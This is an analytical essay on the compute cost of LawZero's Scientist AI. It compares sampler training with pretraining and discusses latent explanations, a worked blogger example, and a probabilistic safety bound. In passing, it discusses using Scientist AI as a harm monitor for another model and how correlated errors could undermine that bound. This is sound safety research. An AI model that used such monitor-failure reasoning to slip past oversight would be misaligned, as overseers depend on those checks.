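Suppose a language model and a sampler use the same number of operations. The language model ends up with some forward KL to human text, and the sampler with some reverse KL to a posterior. The two KLs have different targets and are measured in different directions, so comparing them doesn't show which model is more accurate.

Even for a single target, the comparison can depend on how performance is measured. Shen and colleagues tested whether their chess models solved a puzzle in one attempt and whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning steadily improved the first score. For the larger models, it barely changed the second, and using the same compute for more pretraining often helped more. Success in 16 attempts roughly measures how varied a model's attempts still are, which is closer to what matters for sampling a posterior.

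The error also grows with length, because by the chain rule the forward KL for a whole passage is the sum of the average errors at each token. An error of 0.01 nats per token would be very small for a language model. Over a theory of 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, so the model typically gives a theory drawn from the target about 1/22,000 of its correct probability. A model can therefore predict the next token very well and still be badly wrong about the relative probabilities of whole theories.

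### When a direct comparison is sound

A statement that a sampler needs so many times the compute of pretraining has a clear meaning under these conditions:

- Both methods have the same target, or someone has shown that the two targets are about equally hard to learn.
- The comparison fixes an error and asks how much compute each method needs to reach it. The measure has to detect missing modes, which usually requires samples from the target. Since the compute needed for a given pretraining loss keeps falling, the pretraining figure also needs a date.
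- The sampler's total includes all the candidates used for search, any MCMC runs, and the full cost of evaluating R. Failed runs count as well. In CantoneseLLM v2, they raised the total for reinforcement learning from 1,697 GPU-hours to 2,472.
- Both totals use the same unit. In Coretti and colleagues' experiments, a learned sampler needed far fewer density evaluations than MCMC but saved only about 30% of the time.
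- Both networks start untrained, or the sampler's total includes the pretraining of the model it started from.
- If a computer produced the training samples, their production counts. If people produced them, the comparison says so.
- Both totals cover the same amount of use after training.

The last condition can decide whether to train a sampler at all. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez et al., 2026) compared several methods on alanine dipeptide with 200,000 density evaluations each. Only the paper's own method and a form of parallel tempering found all the modes, and neither trains a network. The paper describes neural samplers as complementary to MCMC, because training takes so many evaluations that it is worthwhile only if the sampler is used repeatedly. Pretraining compute is usually spread over an enormous number of questions, but a sampler that answers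 questions about only one dataset may never get that many.

Experiments on small targets can meet most of these conditions. Of the experiments described earlier, *PosteriorBench* comes closest to meeting them all, because it counts failed attempts and measures error against exact samples.

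## Does the comparison hold for Scientist AI?

Scientist AI, as Bengio and others first proposed it in 2025, included a sampler for whole theories. The 2026 version centres on a network that estimates the probability of individual statements. Bengio's expectation that Scientist AI will take about as much compute as ordinary training refers to this version.

### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. The world model is therefore a sampler, trained on an unnormalized density (prior times likelihood) with methods such as GFlowNets.

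The paper contrasts this with training on a dataset of examples. It acknowledges that the sampler can miss modes, and compares the sampler to a visually impaired person searching for mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, it suggests giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that the system can at least score those. By then, researchers had tried the training methods only on theories that covered a single domain and were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading language models to write.

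The density is also hard to evaluate. Most theories leave open many details that affect the data, so the likelihood is a sum over all the ways those details could turn out. The paper proposes estimating this sum with the inference machine, which is still learning. If the machine underestimates the likelihood of theories that are hard to calculate with, the sampler learns to avoid them. The paper argues that this is partly reasonable, since chemists also use approximate theories instead of deriving everything from quantum physics. But the sampler's target then depends on how much compute the inference machine has had.

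The paper predicts large savings in data. The rules of Go fit on one page, although playing well takes a large network, and a program given the rules can generate as many practice games as it needs. A good world model could likewise generate unlimited training examples for the inference machine, so the paper concludes that only compute limits how far such a system can improve. This removes one of pretraining's constraints, but it also means that dataset size no longer indicates how much compute to use.

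### The 2026 design

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues call the main network the Predictor. It takes a statement y and context x, and estimates the posterior probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05.

Scientist AI uses the same raw training data as language models, but a step called contextualization first sorts them into two kinds of record. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that someone said or wrote something. The Predictor can then learn that the Flat Earth Society published a claim about the Earth's motion without learning to treat the claim as true.

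Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for contextualization but no complete algorithm. Contextualization needn't take much compute. If a language model as large as the Predictor, with N parameters, read the whole corpus and wrote a reformatted version of the same length, it would use 4N operations per token, two-thirds of the 6N used in pretraining. A model a tenth as large would use about 7% of pretraining compute, and developers could reuse the reformatted corpus.

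The records often don't contain the facts that people most want to know. The design treats these facts as latent statements, whose truth the system never observes and has to infer. A component called the Explainer proposes a few latent statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. If the record is that a blogger called a bridge unsafe, one latent statement must be that the bridge is unsafe, and another might be that the blogger exaggerates. After training, the system can improve an answer by averaging it over several sets of explanations.

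Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but they don't commit to a particular loss. This requirement defines perfect training but doesn't determine how much compute it takes to get close. Trajectory balance has a similar property, yet a sampler trained with Kim and colleagues' plain version of it was still far from a two-dimensional target after 100 million evaluations.

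### What Bengio and LawZero have said about cost

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that Scientist AI can use the same networks and optimization method as current models, and that only the objective and the data processing differ. He therefore expects no significant difference in cost, apart from the cost of building the system, trying it out and scaling it up. He describes the training as "much closer to what we do in pretraining" than to reinforcement learning, but because the objective is new, "we do need to try it out and see how it works".

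Wiblin and Bengio also discuss a company that trains a Scientist AI to monitor a model it has already built. Wiblin estimates that this would double the compute if the monitor were equally capable, and Bengio agrees this is roughly right. That estimate assumes that the two models take the same compute to train, so it isn't separate evidence that they do. Bengio thinks a monitor specialized in predicting harm could need less.

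Claim 4.9 of the 2026 paper is that a Predictor that approximates its target well could also predict the next token of a text. For any beginning of a text, one can form the statement that the next token is "bridge". A language model outputs the probabilities of such statements, one for each token in the vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a successful Predictor retains this information "with the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs", a phrase that could be mistaken for a compute estimate.

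This argument starts from a Predictor that has already succeeded at its own objective, so it can't show how much compute success takes. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement that they haven't verified empirically. They also describe the exact posterior as intractable in general, and leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited compute to future work. They assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the queries it will receive in use. This assumption doesn't specify a rate of convergence, so a training method that needed a thousand times the compute of pretraining would also satisfy it.

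### From the same network to the same cost

Bengio's reasoning in the interview amounts to this argument:

1. Scientist AI uses the same kinds of network and the same optimizer as a language model.
2. It learns from the same raw data.
3. Its objective is close to maximum likelihood.
4. Therefore, training it costs about the same.

Since the network, optimizer and data are shared, learning from one token takes about 6N operations in both cases, and the number of tokens of human text is the same. But the total compute also depends on how much text the Explainer generates and how many updates the Predictor needs to become accurate.

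The amount of generated text can change the total considerably. Suppose each record has 100 tokens, each explanation has another 100, and the Explainer is as large as the Predictor. Generating an explanation takes 2N operations per token, and the Predictor then trains on both the explanation and the record.

| Training on one record | Operations | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 600N | 1 |
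| With one explanation | 1,400N | 2.3 |
| With four explanations | 5,600N | 9.3 |
| With four explanations for one record in ten, none for the rest | 1,100N on average | 1.8 |

The number of explanations has not been settled, so the total compute could be close to that of pretraining. Running that much compute would take longer than the table suggests, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

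Using the system after training takes more compute. Each answer requires at least three queries, one to produce the answer and two, before its release, to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases it and if it withholds it. Averaging over explanations can take many samples when the harm is improbable. If each set of explanations led to a definite yes or no, estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 sets. Fewer sets are enough if each gives an intermediate probability.

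All these figures are for a fixed amount of training. The Predictor's eventual accuracy depends on whether the data contain answers to what it has to learn.

### Statements with and without samples

| What the Predictor has to learn | Where an answer could come from | Samples in the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote what, when and where | The records | Yes |
| Program outputs, proved theorems, measurements | The records, and for programs also new runs | Yes |
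| Consequences of the data that nobody has worked out | Further computation, which may be very long | No |
| Whether a reported claim is true | Inference, or sometimes an independent check | Rarely |
| What a person intended or believed | Inference only | No |
| Which causal theory is right | Prior times likelihood | No |

The comparison with pretraining holds for the first two rows. Each record provides a known answer, and held-out records can be used to measure progress. However, the Predictor must learn which record comes next. Judging only whether recorded statements are true would teach it little, because the dataset contains only true statements and a network could answer yes every time.

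Latent statements change the calculation. Let c be a record and z a possible combination of latent statements that explains it. The probability of the record is then

P(c) = Σ P(z) × P(c | z)

where the sum runs over all possible z. This sum is a normalizing constant, and P(z) × P(c | z) is the unnormalized density of the posterior over explanations. Even if the Explainer only had to choose yes or no for 50 given statements, the sum would have about 10¹⁵ terms. Predicting records directly avoids the sum, as in pretraining. Predicting them through explanations means solving a small version of the sampler's problem for each record.

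Good predictions of the records also don't guarantee good estimates of the latent statements. Consider a blogger who comments on many bridges, and two theories about the blogger and the bridges:

| | Careful blogger | Alarmist blogger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bridges that are unsafe | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a warning if a bridge is unsafe | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chance of a warning if a bridge is safe | 0.3 | 0.5 |
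| Share of bridges with a warning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability that a bridge with a warning is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Both theories predict a warning for 60% of bridges, so they have the same loss on held-out warnings. If their priors are also equal, the posterior probability that a bridge with a warning is unsafe is the average of 0.75 and 0.33, or 0.54. A network that has learned only the careful-blogger theory outputs 0.75, and the error doesn't show up in its loss. The 2025 paper makes the same criticism of maximum likelihood, which doesn't penalize a learner for relying on one explanation when several fit equally well.

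### How far other records help

Other records can often distinguish between such theories. If inspectors examined 100 of the bridges and found 48 unsafe, that would practically rule out the alarmist theory. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be common, because one latent fact has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and claims from many sources. A wrong interpretation might explain some of these records, but it would usually conflict with others.

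This connection to the data also makes the search easier than searching for a hidden string. A partly right explanation makes many records more probable, so training gets some indication of which explanations to improve. The corpus also contains many explanations written by people, and an Explainer can learn to propose similar ones. These are much better candidates than random text, though they are not samples from the posterior.

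Claims alone can reveal how reliable the sources are. Suppose three bloggers judge the same bridges and their errors are independent. How often they agree then generally determines the share of unsafe bridges and each blogger's error rates, except that swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout would fit the claims equally well. Something outside the claims has to determine which is which, and this may be one reason the design needs verified facts. Bengio says in the interview that the system couldn't learn without any, because it learns from them how to express what is true as opposed to what somebody said.

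But sources often copy one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The link between words and facts could also fail. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) says that verified facts provide little training data and that latent statements have to make up for this. Bengio says the hardest part of the programme might be preventing the meaning of these latent statements from drifting during training. Bengio has arguments that it won't drift but can't completely rule it out, and suggests tests that compare what the statements mean with what they mean in an ordinary language model.

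Researchers can check some latent statements by withholding known facts from the model. In the interview, Bengio agrees that one could train a model to predict past events using only earlier data. Over many questions, about 12% of the statements it gives a 12% probability should turn out to be true. However, a forecaster also passes this test if it gives every statement a probability equal to the overall share that are true. There may also never be an answer to check against for statements about people's motives or about theories that no experiment has tested.

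### Answering questions without writing theories

The Predictor only has to answer yes-or-no questions, not generate a complete theory of the world. Each question has just two probabilities, so making them add up to 1 doesn't require a large sum. The Predictor doesn't need to distinguish theories that give the same answer to a question, so it could miss many theories and still be accurate on most everyday questions. Prior-data fitted networks show that a network can answer questions directly, though their training data come from simulations with known answers.

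A question with a short answer, such as whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, can still take a great deal of computation to answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequences of the data can take a lot of compute to work out, and they don't assume that the Predictor will find them all.

Without samples, the training signal for latent statements has to come partly from consistency. The Predictor's answers to related questions must fit together. For example, the probability that a bridge is safe and the probability that it is unsafe must add up to 1. Bengio and colleagues intend the loss to penalize violations. But the answers derived from the careful-blogger theory are all consistent with one another, and so are those derived from the alarmist theory. To reach 0.54, the training has to include both theories and weight them correctly.

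In the interview, Bengio says he expects the system's probabilities to stay far from 0 and 1 in domains where it has too little information or training. But missing a theory can move them closer to 0 or 1. In the example with four theories, theory 00 had a posterior probability of 1/8. If an action is harmful only under 00, the correct probability of harm is also 1/8, but a system that never considers 00 reports 0. Bengio plans to have the system estimate the error in its own answers and refuse to answer when the estimated error is large. This helps only if the estimation method can detect theories that the Explainer never proposed.

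### A safety bound that doesn't wait for convergence

Bengio and colleagues designed their main safety result to apply at every step of training, so it doesn't depend on the Predictor having reached the posterior. If it works, developers may not need to pay for full convergence to get a safe system. The result concerns Predictors that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen threshold, even though the system withholds any answer that it estimates to be too risky. It has this form:

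Probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their illustration, a chatbot can cause the specified harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 10,000 critical messages. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

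They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and errors from an incomplete search may be far from independent. Suppose the Explainer never proposes the theory that a certain style of conversation harms people. The Predictor could then underestimate the risk of all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of training runs missed that theory, the chance of making all the errors would be about 1%. The bound would still be true, but C would have to be enormous. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. That is a good reason to expect no deliberate search for harmful errors, but the errors could still have a common cause.

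The bound also doesn't guarantee that the Predictor is useful. A Predictor that gave every statement a probability of one half would be harmless but useless. Bengio and colleagues distinguish harmlessness from competitive performance, which depends on their assumptions about accuracy, and they list efficient approximation of the posterior as future work.

### The cost of starting from scratch

Under this design, developers can't initialize the Predictor from a pretrained language model. The safety argument assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare at the start of training, which is plausible for randomly initialized networks but less so for a model that has learned to imitate people, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues also want the Predictor to learn the difference between claims and facts only from contextualized data.

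Developers therefore can't reuse the compute that went into existing models, and need a full training run on the corpus in addition to any compute spent on explanations. The Explainer also starts without useful proposals, but it can learn many from the corpus during the same run. The rule applies to the Predictor's initial parameters, so a separate language model could perhaps suggest explanations in the meantime.

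In the interview, Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had by then raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper, and Bengio considers it worth trying, but he says it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

### Tests so far

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, describes a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. Neither the release nor the paper reports results from a trained Predictor or a measurement of its training compute. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that researchers were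 still building the system.

Wiblin doubted in the interview that Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because if it were, AI companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't seen the mathematics, which was unpublished at the time, and that competition left them little attention for a different method. Their lack of investment is therefore weak evidence about how much compute Scientist AI would need.

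LawZero plans a more direct test. Bengio wants to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each one's capability and honesty with those of an open-weight language model of the same size, trained on the same data. The comparison could also settle part of the question about compute if LawZero counted all the compute used, including for explanations that the training discarded. To check the latent statements, researchers could add a small simulated world in which a program first chooses the facts and then generates texts that people write about them. The chosen facts would be exact samples from the posterior given those texts, so researchers could use them to find explanations that the Predictor had missed.
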